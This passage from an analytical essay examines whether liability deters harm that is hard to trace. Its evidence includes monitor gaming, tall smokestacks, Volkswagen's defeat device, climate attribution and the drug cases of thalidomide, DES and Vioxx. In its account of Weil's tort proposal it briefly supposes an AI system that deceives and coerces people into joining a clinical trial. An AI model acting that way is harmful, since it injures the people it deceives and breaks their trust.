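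Internal records can be the most direct evidence of a company's motives. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) studies DuPont, a chemical company that emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. According to an earlier summary of the paper, documents disclosed in trials ruled out ignorance and bad governance as explanations, and suggested that DuPont had made a rational decision to pollute. This is evidence that DuPont deliberately chose to cause harm, but not that it preferred this harm to another because it was harder to trace.

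A lack of such documents proves little. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the incentive not to know also discourages companies from keeping records. A company that carefully steered toward harm that is hard to trace might therefore leave the same files as one that never considered whether its harm could be traced.

Contracts that shift responsibility are easier to find. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, alleges that leading developers use them to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can barely test or fix the underlying model. Nissenbaum also listed software companies' disclaimers of liability as a barrier to accountability, separate from the problem of many hands. Such contracts are deliberate, but they don't necessarily make harm harder to trace.

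### Adding up the losses

According to the late-punishment reply, a company that looks safe from a lawsuit by any single victim can still be punished for the harm to all of them together. In a *class action*, one lawsuit covers many people with similar claims, so losses too small to justify separate suits can become worth pursuing. State prosecutors can seek penalties for how a company treated the public, often without showing which customers lost money. Epidemiologists can establish general causation years after a product's release, or find a vulnerable group whose relative risk is above 2.

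A class action spreads the cost of suing, but it does not change the relative risk. If 2.1 million fraud victims sue together, the probability of causation for each of them is still just under 5 per cent, so they would still lose unless the court accepts some form of proportional liability. Prosecutors can avoid this difficulty if the law lets them prosecute the company for its conduct without proving who was injured, but they still need to discover the conduct.

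Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that even a well-designed liability system would deter too little. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Harms spread over many victims or several jurisdictions are hard to litigate, and some harms, such as damage to public debate, cause no injury that a court would compensate. The authors would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, but they allow that the threat of long litigation can itself influence a company.

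### What a late payment costs today

Suppose that each of the 100,000 extra fraud victims loses $3,000, or $300 million in total, and that the company certainly has to pay the whole sum in 15 years. If it can earn 8 per cent a year on its money, the payment costs it today

**$300 million / 1.08¹⁵ ≈ $95 million**

The company therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $95 million on preventing losses of $300 million. Uncertainty reduces the figure further.

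| Delay before paying $300 million | Certain to pay | 50% chance of paying | 20% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $204 million | $102 million | $41 million |
| 15 years | $95 million | $47 million | $19 million |
| 30 years | $30 million | $15 million | $6 million |

Even a discounted payment can change the earlier choice between Designs A and B. If the company pays $90 million for A at once and is certain to pay $300 million for B in 15 years, B costs $95 million in present value, so the company narrowly prefers A. If the chance of having to pay for B falls below about 95 per cent, the company prefers B again.

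Delay distorts the decision here because the victims lose their money now and the company pays later. If the injuries appeared only after 15 years, as with some cancers, a payment then would not be late in the same sense. A court could also cancel the benefit of delay by adding interest. At 8 per cent, $300 million grows to about $952 million over 15 years.

More generally, let *H* be the harm when it occurs, *r* the company's annual return on its money, *t* the number of years before it pays and *q* the chance that it pays at all. For the expected payment to cost as much as the harm, the company must owe

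**H × (1 + r)ᵗ / q**

With a 50 per cent chance of payment, that comes to about $1.9 billion in the fraud case. Courts can sometimes award *punitive damages*, a sum on top of compensation for the victims' losses. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Diffuse harm fits that description, but a court can increase an award only if somebody wins one. If no victim can ever prove a case, *q* is zero and no multiple is large enough to deter the injurer.

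The pollution eventually cost DuPont around $1 billion. Yet an earlier version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* concluded that polluting had been the best choice for shareholders even if the company anticipated its legal liability, because so much time would pass before it paid. This is only one case, and researchers could study it closely only because litigation made the documents public, but it shows that a large eventual payment is not enough to establish deterrence.

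The people who choose a design may have left by the time the company has to pay for the harm. If one manager in seven left each year, only about a tenth of those who launched a product would remain after 15 years. A future payment could still affect them if investors foresaw it and the share price fell immediately, but investors would have to know about the harm.

To be deterred, the company must also expect the legal rule that will eventually make it liable. When drug companies sold DES, they had no reason to plan for courts dividing liability by market share. Those courts could compensate victims and warn later manufacturers, but they were too late to deter the original companies. Late punishment will deter an AI developer only if the developer expects that someone will detect the harm, that it will still be able to pay, and that the sum will be large enough to offset the delay and the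 chance of escaping liability. The people making the decision must also have some reason to care about that sum now.

### Weil's proposal to charge for harm and risk

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Weil (2024) argues that legislators should widen liability rules before harm happens, because the expectation of liability, rather than the award itself, shapes companies' decisions.

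Weil would hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing such systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that takes the standard precautions may escape liability even if releasing the system was too dangerous. Similarly, a court asks whether a driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth its risks to other people.

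Strict liability cannot deter a catastrophe so large that the company could never pay for it. Weil proposes charging the company for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court awards them $10 million in compensation and also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million in punitive damages.

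Weil acknowledges that American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. It would also be hard to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, though he points out that regulators face the same problem with less information. His method needs frequent near misses, which he calls "warning shots". With 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten they could account for far less.

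He would also require developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. This would partly solve the discounting problem, because the company would pay premiums from the day it deployed a system. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums might influence companies more reliably than the remote prospect of a lawsuit. But an insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, so a harm that nobody can prove would add little to the premium.

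The proposal does much less for diffuse harm. A fraud victim would still have to prove that the assistant caused her loss. Because the proposal raises the cost of attributable harm alone, it could even strengthen the incentive to choose Design B. Weil recognises a related danger in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal: companies might prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base punitive damages on how far precautions against those accidents also reduce the catastrophic risk.

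For climate change, Weil prefers a tax to liability, because emissions are easy to measure while particular damage is nearly impossible to trace to a particular emission. He expects AI harms to be more concentrated and traceable, and the suicide case fits that expectation. He concedes that liability works poorly for structural harms and long chains of causation, and that nobody could sue over the spread of misinformation. Neither remedy covers an assistant that slightly weakens its users' judgement, because the victims cannot trace their losses and the government has nothing as measurable as carbon emissions to tax.

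Other reforms address the problem of many hands more directly. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and widens the set of companies that may be liable for them. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would authorise *joint and several liability* across the companies involved in an AI product. A victim could then collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, which would divide the cost among themselves. The victim would not have to work out each company's share, but would still have to prove that the product caused the injury.

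Legislators can also limit developers' liability before any delayed punishment takes effect. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit when people can sue developers over events such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only to developers that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Developers that expect to win such limits have less reason to fear having to pay damages in 15 years.

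## Evidence from emissions and industrial hazards

Air pollution allows several tests of the steering claim in which only other people's ability to detect the harm changes. A power plant's managers know what it emits, but government monitors sample the surrounding air only in certain places and, at many sites, only on certain days. Researchers can use satellites, wind records and readings from inside the chimneys to find out what happens elsewhere and at other times.

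Regulators impose most of the penalties in these cases. Under the American Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air, and state and local governments run the monitors. If an area exceeds a limit, the EPA can declare it in *nonattainment*. Existing factories there may then have to install expensive equipment, and new factories must use the cleanest available technology, whatever it costs. The evidence is therefore stronger on how polluters and governments respond to measurement than on how companies respond to the prospect of paying damages.

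### Tall smokestacks

The air standards of the early 1970s applied to air at ground level, and regulators checked compliance near the source. A coal plant could meet the standards by emitting less, or by releasing the same smoke from a taller stack so that faster winds carried it away. In 1972 the EPA approved a Georgia plan that let plants raise their stacks instead of cutting emissions, according to the law journal note *Good Engineering Practice and the Tall Stack Rules* (1989). The Government Accountability Office's *Air Quality* (2011) reports that the United States had two stacks taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

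A taller stack can turn a local harm with one obvious source into a diffuse one. It helps the people who live beside the plant, but it does not reduce the total amount of pollution. The gases travel hundreds of miles and react to form fine particles, ozone and acid rain. People downwind breathe a mixture from many plants, so someone whose asthma gets worse can't tell which plant was responsible.

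A federal appeals court ruled in 1974 that states could rely on taller stacks only where emission limits were unachievable, infeasible or insufficient. Congress followed in 1977 with section 123 of the Clean Air Act, which leaves companies free to build as high as they like but removes the regulatory reward for doing so. When regulators set a plant's emission limit, they model how its smoke will spread. Section 123 forbids them to count any height beyond what is needed to stop nearby buildings or terrain from dragging the smoke down to the ground. For most newer stacks on level ground, the creditable height is 65 metres (about 213 feet) or the result of this formula, whichever is greater:

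**creditable height = H + 1.5 × L**

*H* is the height of the nearby building and *L* is its height or width, whichever is smaller. For a boiler house 240 feet high and 300 feet wide, the formula gives 240 + (1.5 × 240) = 600 feet. If the company builds an 800-foot stack beside it, regulators calculate the emission limit as if the stack were 600 feet tall, so the extra 200 feet does not raise the limit.

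At the end of 2010, 172 coal plants still had a total of 284 stacks at least 500 feet tall, according to GAO, and about half of the stacks were more than 30 years old. The EPA did not settle how to calculate the creditable height until 1985, and the courts largely upheld its method in 1988. States could supply the creditable height for 48 stacks built after that, and 17 of those stacks exceeded it. Some utility officials said they wanted extra protection against smoke being dragged down, or needed to clear the walls of a valley. These reasons are plausible, so a stack's height alone is poor evidence of its owner's motive.

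Tall stacks are still the clearest example of a rule that led companies to choose a design that made harm more diffuse. But the power companies built them openly, and at first with the EPA's approval, to meet a standard that regulators checked close to the plant. They may not have cared whether people hundreds of miles away could trace the smoke.

### Building near the downwind border

A plant's location also affects who breathes its smoke. If the plant is near the downwind edge of a state, that state gets the jobs and taxes while its neighbour gets most of the pollution. The company may face less opposition, because the people harmed cannot vote where the plant operates.

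*How states make their own air pollution somebody else's problem* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2017) tests whether polluters cluster near downwind state borders by comparing 16,211 major air polluters with 20,536 sites that generate hazardous solid waste. The waste sites are a useful comparison because they also need roads, water and nearby towns, but the wind doesn't carry solid waste away. The odds that a facility was an air polluter rather than a waste site were 22.4 per cent lower at the point farthest from the downwind border than at the border. If air polluters made up half of the facilities at the border, they would make up about 44 per cent at the farthest point.

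The pattern was stronger for facilities with highly toxic emissions. It was also stronger in states that used financial incentives to attract industry, and weaker in states with strong environmental programmes, according to Monogan and colleagues' summary, *Gone with the Wind* (American Journal of Political Science, 2016). Public policy therefore seems to matter, but the researchers could not tell whether state governments or companies were mainly responsible.

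In *Downwind and Out*, Morehouse and Rubin (2026) compared coal plants with gas plants, which emit much less and face less pressure from regulators. Coal plants often stand near borders because they need water and many borders follow rivers, but that does not explain why they would be on one side of a county rather than the other. For each plant, Morehouse and Rubin measured how much of its home county lay downwind and how much upwind. If nobody had considered the wind when choosing sites, the downwind area should be smaller than the upwind area about half of the time.

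An earlier draft, *Do polluters use borders and wind to strategically locate?* (2021), gives detailed results for 515 coal plants and 1,258 gas plants.

| Where the downwind area is smaller than the upwind area | Expected by chance | Coal plants | Gas plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the home county | 50% | 57.7% | 48.6% |
| In the home state | 50% | 54.2% | 45.7% |
| In both | 25% | 35.3% | 24.6% |

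For 297 coal plants, less of the county lay downwind of the plant than upwind, about 40 more plants than expected by chance. An excess this large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The gas plants showed no such pattern.

The dates make it harder to attribute this siting pattern to regulation. About 58 per cent of coal plants had the smaller area downwind, whether they were built before or after Congress passed the first Clean Air Act in 1963. Companies that built earlier had no federal air standards to evade. They may have wanted to avoid complaints from neighbours, or local officials may have wanted to spare their own residents. Morehouse and Rubin conclude that the act did not stop the practice, and their figures also suggest that it was not the original cause.

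The published version reports that half of a coal plant's emissions leave the state within six hours and 99 per cent leave the county. Officials where the pollution ends up have no power over the plant, so they can do little about it directly even when they know its source. The siting studies are therefore evidence that decision-makers export harm, but only partial evidence that they make it harder to trace.

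### Cleaner air on the days that count

The timing of pollution is a clearer test than its location. To save money, the EPA allows many sites to measure airborne particles only once every six days, and it has published the schedule in advance. No natural process follows a six-day cycle, so the air should be equally dirty on monitored and unmonitored days unless people are responding to the schedule.

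*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that were monitored only on some days. Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7 per cent when a county's reading for the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and was not detectable when recent readings were far below it.

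Several comparisons make other explanations unlikely. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that followed a similar six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When officials permanently closed a monitor, the gap around it disappeared, even though the official calendar continued.

When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have been running and stayed much the same on the other days. If factories had been postponing dirty work until nobody was measuring, those other days should have become cleaner. The pattern suggests that people had temporarily cut pollution for the test without moving it to other days. In the terms of the steering claim, they concentrated their care on the measured days and neglected the rest.

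Local governments were probably involved, because the EPA judges whole areas by their monitors, and a factory owner would not normally know last month's readings or be able to organise the other factories. Zou found that local authorities were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on monitored days. These warnings ask people to drive less and use less energy, which can lower the reading. The scheduling seems to have affected about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap between monitored and unmonitored days, and industry probably contributed as well. Large gaps were more common in areas with a concentration of wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can adjust their output.

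Officials can also turn off air pollution monitors. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) describes a monitor on a firehouse roof in Jersey City that stopped working for 13 days around a notorious traffic jam in 2013. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, but over seven years the monitor was a third less likely to collect data on days when the city had warned of bad air.

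Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run continuously and found clusters with similar patterns in at least 14 metropolitan areas. Suspicion falls on the state and local agencies that run the monitors, because they also forecast pollution and face consequences if their area breaks the rules. EPA officials suggested that agencies might shut monitors down for maintenance to prepare for high pollution. Mu and colleagues replied that the shutdowns caused the monitors to miss the peaks they were being prepared to measure. This evidence can identify suspicious monitors, but it cannot prove why anyone switched off a particular one.

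The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) looked for the same problem in later data, from 2014 to 2020. When monitors were not running, fine-particle pollution was about 4 per cent higher around sites meant to measure every day and about 9 per cent higher around sites meant to measure every third day. The result for sites meant to measure every sixth day was inconclusive.

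This differs from Zou's result, which showed a gap at six-day sites and no significant gap at the other two kinds. Zou compared scheduled days with unscheduled ones, while the inspector general's staff compared days when monitors ran with days when they did not. A monitor that is supposed to run every day may stop because of a fault or bad weather, and either might coincide with dirty air, so Zou's comparison, which relies on the schedule, has a firmer basis.

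The EPA Office of Inspector General also examined individual monitoring sites. Of 423 that ran intermittently, 151 had significantly dirtier air when their monitors were off, although some sites showed the opposite. Counting the missing pollution would have pushed 31 of the suspicious sites, including a few that ran daily, over the legal limit. The evaluation found no proof of malicious behaviour at any particular site, but it mentioned an allegation that a company in Texas had used near-real-time data from the state to adjust its emissions and keep pollution readings low at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma cut off the same company's access to such data after a similar allegation.

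Industry representatives had told the EPA that tracking the monitoring schedule would not be worth the effort for a factory. The inspector general still recommended that the EPA stop publicising the schedule and regularly screen for suspicious sites, and the agency agreed to both.

### Emitting more when the wind is right

Stronger evidence about companies comes from coal plants that respond to the wind. *Go with the Wind* (Sun 2025, formerly titled *Disguised Pollution*) studied their daily emissions from 2011 to 2022. When the wind blows from the nearest air monitor towards a plant, it carries the plant's pollution away from the monitor, so managers who want to keep the reading low would choose those days to save money on pollution control.

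Sun gave each day a score from −1, when the wind blew straight from the plant to the monitor, to +1, when it blew straight the other way. An increase of one standard deviation in this score (about 0.7) was associated with a 0.8 per cent rise in sulphur dioxide emissions and a 0.4 per cent rise in nitrogen oxides. The plants emitted more of both pollutants per unit of fuel, but did not burn significantly more coal or generate significantly more electricity, which suggests that they partly turned off their pollution controls. Carbon dioxide per unit of fuel did not change, as expected, because the plants generally had no equipment for removing it. Gas plants showed no response to the wind.

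The response seemed to depend on how easily regulators could trace the pollution. In counties with few polluters, where a high reading would point to one plant, sulphur dioxide rose by 1.7 per cent. In counties with many, where a high reading would not identify the plant responsible, Sun found no significant response. She also found none when the nearest monitor was in another state, whose regulators had no authority over the plant. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, so neither is conclusive. Still, the first is the closest this research comes to supporting the steering claim, because it suggests that companies adjust their conduct most where others could otherwise trace the harm to them.

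Plants in nonattainment counties increased their emissions by about the same percentage as plants elsewhere. Sun reports a larger response in nonattainment counties, at 249 pounds of sulphur dioxide a day against roughly 133 elsewhere, but plants in those counties emitted about twice as much to begin with.

The savings also look too small for managers to take a legal risk. The average rise was 172 pounds a day, and removing a ton of sulphur dioxide costs a plant $84 to $265, according to figures quoted in the paper, so a plant would save between $7 and $23 a day. The average could include a few plants that save much more on a few windy days, and Sun found that the effect came mainly from days with the strongest winds. But the small sum is a reason to be cautious until other researchers repeat the result.

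### Volkswagen's defeat device

In Volkswagen's case, it is clear who acted and why. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of selling diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by using portable instruments to measure emissions while driving the cars.

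Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. It admitted that supervisors turned to the software after realising they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American limit and attract enough buyers. The supervisors acted intentionally, so neither selection nor by-product is needed to explain the software's use.

The extra pollution was diffuse whether or not anyone discovered the software, so no one with asthma could have shown that a Volkswagen caused an attack. The software hid the company's conduct from regulators, but once they found the software, prosecutors did not need to identify anyone the fumes had injured. The case shows that engineers will design a product to cheat a known test when passing honestly is expensive. It also shows that a company can pay large penalties for a diffuse harm if its cheating leaves evidence.

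### Hazards that outlast the company

Companies can also escape liability by having no assets left when victims make claims. This works best for *latent harm*, which appears long after the exposure that caused it. A small company can expose its workers to a carcinogen for ten years, distribute its profits and close before the first cancer appears. A large company that did the same work would still have assets for the victims to claim.

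Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, argued that large companies had responded to the risk of liability by leaving hazardous work to small ones. Across American industries, they found that the number of small companies had grown more between 1967 and 1980 in industries where workers were more exposed to carcinogens. They estimated that the wish to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20 per cent.

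Hamilton objected that more small companies can enter an industry without any of them trying to evade liability. A growing market may attract them, or a new technique may make small factories cheaper to run. Counts of companies alone cannot distinguish these explanations from evasion, because nobody randomly chose which industries would be hazardous. A change in liability that affected some companies but not others doing similar work would provide more convincing evidence.

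*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies the effects of a court ruling about Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic sites. When a subsidiary pollutes the ground and cannot afford the clean-up, the EPA may try to make its parent company pay. Before 1998, federal appeals courts in some regions allowed this if the parent could control the subsidiary, while courts in other regions required the parent to have been more directly involved. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court adopted the narrower rule nationwide. This gave parents in the first group of regions protection that parents in the second group largely already had.

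Over the next five years, subsidiaries' plants in the first group increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. The comparison allowed for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so higher production does not explain the increase. The plants also carried out 15 to 17 per cent fewer projects to reduce pollution by changing their production process. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter.

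This is good evidence that companies take less care when they expect to pay less for harm, which is one premise of the steering claim. It does not show steering itself, because the EPA could still tell which plant had left the waste in the ground.

A later study in the Strategic Management Journal found that each extra layer in a company's hierarchy of subsidiaries was associated with a 39 per cent increase in toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This association may not be causal, because companies in dirtier businesses may have more layers for other reasons. Akey and Appel's study deals with that problem better because the court ruling it examines changed liability without changing what the plants made.

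### Greenhouse gases

Climate change would be a diffuse harm even if no company had tried to make it one. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for centuries, so a plant's location, the height of its stack and the wind direction make no difference to the climate. A company that burns coal adds to the same total as everyone else, and could not have separated its gas from the rest even if it had wanted its share of the damage to be traceable. The size of the harm is therefore not evidence that anyone aimed for it.

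Climate damage can still be partly traced to individual companies. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He argued that melting ice had swollen a lake above the city, which threatened to flood his house. Researchers had attributed about 0.47 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions to RWE, so he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protection, or around €17,000. His claim applied proportional liability to a harm that had not yet happened.

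In May 2025 a higher regional court in Hamm, Germany, rejected his claim because it found only about a 1 per cent chance that a flood would reach his house within 30 years. But it also held that German law could in principle make a large emitter, even a distant one, pay a share of the cost of preventing such damage. The court did not treat the existence of millions of other emitters as a bar to the claim.

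Scientists have meanwhile improved the calculation. They estimate how much warming contributed to a heatwave by comparing its probability in today's climate with its probability in a modelled climate without human emissions. If a heatwave that would have come every 50 years without human emissions now comes every ten, the relative risk is 5, and warming accounts for 80 per cent of the current risk. That figure covers all emitters together, so researchers isolate one company's contribution by running the model again with only that company's emissions added or removed.

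Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated that emissions linked to the oil company Chevron caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. The range is wide because every step of the estimate is uncertain, from emissions to warming, from warming to heat, and from heat to lost income. Quilcaille and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied 213 heatwaves. They found that each fossil fuel or cement producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves, depending on the producer, that would have been virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate.

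These estimates depend on records that let researchers reconstruct how much coal, oil and gas each company sold over many decades. Because researchers know how much carbon dioxide each ton produces, they can divide up the damage even though carbon dioxide itself carries no sign of who released it. But most of the emissions took place before anyone could do this calculation, and when the Hamm court ruled, no court had yet made an emitter pay on the basis of it.

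### Making a missing record expensive

An agency that expects a day of bad air pollution can gain by not measuring it, because of how regulators treat missing readings. Under the air standards, a monitor may usually miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter. Regulators generally ignore the missing days, in effect assuming they were no worse than the rest. Mu and colleagues point out that regulators in practice treat even an area with too little data to classify like one that meets the standard.

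The Acid Rain Program reverses this incentive for power plants. Since 1995, a plant in the programme has had to hold one permit, called an allowance, for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. It can buy allowances from other plants or sell those it doesn't need, so every recorded ton costs it money. Instruments in the chimney measure the gas continuously. When they fail, the plant has to fill the gap in the data with a substitute figure, which is less favourable to the plant the longer the gap is and the worse its monitoring record is.

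| Share of operating hours with valid readings | Length of the gap | Sulphur dioxide reading the plant must use |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the readings just before and after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the readings just before and after |
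| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the unit could potentially emit |

Suppose a plant's readings are usually about 100, a tenth of them are above 180, and the highest is 250. If a well-monitored plant loses two days of data, it must report at least 180 for every missing hour. If it has valid readings for only 85 per cent of its operating hours, it must report 250. In either case, it would normally pay less by keeping the instrument working. A short gap at a well-monitored plant can still hide a brief peak, but frequent gaps would move the plant into a harsher category.

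This is the opposite of the immunity for ignorance that Wagner described in chemical testing. The regulator does not have to prove what the plant emitted during the gap or why the instrument failed. But the rule works only because someone has already decided what to measure and has a reasonable idea of how high the figure could go. Regulators cannot substitute a figure in the same way for a harm that nobody has thought to look for.

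For outdoor monitors, Mu and colleagues propose a milder version, in which regulators would estimate missing readings from other monitors within 20 miles. Their method explained about 81 per cent of the variation in known readings, but it could fill only 39 per cent of the gaps because the remaining sites had no suitable neighbours. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the EPA can already substitute the highest reported values at some sites that miss too many readings. An agency that misses no more than the permitted quarter of its readings does not risk this substitution.

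Good records of a chimney's emissions are also not enough if a penalty depends on a different measurement. Instruments at the coal plants in Sun's study measured emissions continuously and reported them to the government every hour. Anyone could have seen from those reports that the plants emitted more when the wind blew away from the outdoor monitors. But regulators used the outdoor monitors to decide whether a county had broken the air standards.

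## Evidence from medicines

Drug injuries are usually easier to trace than injuries from coal smoke, because smoke from different sources mixes, while doctors usually know which drugs a patient took. But some drug injuries are much easier to trace than others. Thalidomide caused malformations that doctors could see at birth. DES caused a rare cancer about twenty years after exposure, and hundreds of companies had sold the same drug. Vioxx, a painkiller, raised the rate of heart attacks, which are common even among people who never took it. If companies pay only for harm that someone can trace to them, the maker of Vioxx should have had the least reason of the three to fear liability.

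### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, reports that the drug reached 46 countries and severely damaged more than 10,000 children. It caused this damage between about 20 and 36 days after conception, so the damage was visible at birth about eight months later. Almost 90 per cent of the affected German children had malformed limbs, according to *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia*. Many survivors also had damaged ears, eyes or internal organs. Each of these defects can have other causes, but they rarely occur together.

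Doctors could therefore recognise the pattern without a large statistical study. Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia independently identified thalidomide as the cause in 1961. The drug left the British market that November and most others by 1962, and the wave of malformations ended. Even such a striking injury took about four years to trace to the drug. Early reports of birth defects either did not mention thalidomide or were met with denials that it was responsible. Mice, the usual test animals, were also less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or monkeys.

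Proving that thalidomide caused birth defects did not guarantee compensation. Vargesson wrote in 2015 that survivors outside Germany had received little compensation, although some had obtained payments by suing local distributors, such as Distillers in Britain and Australia. No prosecution of Grünenthal or its staff succeeded. The company apologised in 2012 without admitting liability, and maintains that it tested the drug to the standards of the time.

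### DES

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved diethylstilbestrol (DES) for preventing miscarriage in 1947. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab* reports that two to four million pregnant women took DES or similar hormones, and that about one in 750 exposed daughters developed clear cell carcinoma. If half of the pregnancies produced daughters, that implies roughly 1,300 to 2,700 cancers. The median age at diagnosis was 19, according to *Very late recurrence of Diethylstilbestrol-related clear cell carcinoma of the cervix*.

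*Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* reports that seven patients diagnosed at one Boston hospital within three years were enough to expose the danger. In 1971 the FDA told companies to stop selling the drug for use in pregnancy.

DES also seems to have harmed the mothers, but no doctor could have noticed. *Long-term cancer risk in women given diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy* (2001) followed two groups of women who had taken it and found a relative risk of 1.27 for breast cancer. The probability of causation is therefore about 21 per cent, too low for a mother to win a lawsuit on that figure alone. If a tenth of the mothers would have developed breast cancer anyway, a relative risk of 1.27 implies 54,000 to 108,000 extra cases. Even the bottom of the study's margin of error, 1.07, implies 14,000 to 28,000, about ten times the number of cancers among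 the daughters. These totals are rough, and the association may not be entirely causal. But they show that the daughters' cancers, which led to hundreds of lawsuits, could be far fewer than the mothers' cancers caused by the same pills, which hardly anyone could prove.

Sandra Smith's case shows why so many daughters could not identify the manufacturer. Her mother took DES in Chicago in 1953, as the Supreme Court of Illinois recounts in *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1990). The clinic dispensed drugs by number, and "Tab 98" meant a 25-milligram DES tablet. By the time Smith sued, both the doctor and the person who bought the clinic's drugs had died. She sued 138 companies but missed 63 of the 81 that might have made the tablets. Twelve defendants proved that their pills had the wrong dose, colour or type, or had never gone to the clinic, and eventually only eight defendants were left. The law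 required manufacturers to keep records for only five years, and the cancer took much longer than that to appear.

### Vioxx

Merck sold Vioxx (rofecoxib) from May 1999 to September 2004, and doctors prescribed it to more than 80 million patients (Kravitz, 2006, *Author's Reply*). It was supposed to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. Merck's VIGOR trial compared the two drugs in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Serious stomach and gut problems were about half as common in the Vioxx group, but *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that heart attacks were five times as common.

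*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out that the trial had no placebo group. The trial's researchers suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks. That would be a remarkable effect for a painkiller, but the trial alone could not rule it out.

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps from returning. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the trial's effects on the heart and blood vessels. About 2,590 people took either Vioxx or a placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping it because the people taking Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, as Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT*.

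No family doctor could have found this effect. The trial's figures imply that 100 patients taking Vioxx for a year would have 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 0.78 on a placebo. Nobody can identify the individual victims, so researchers have to estimate their number. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives figures of about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths.

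### Why Merck paid for a harm below the threshold

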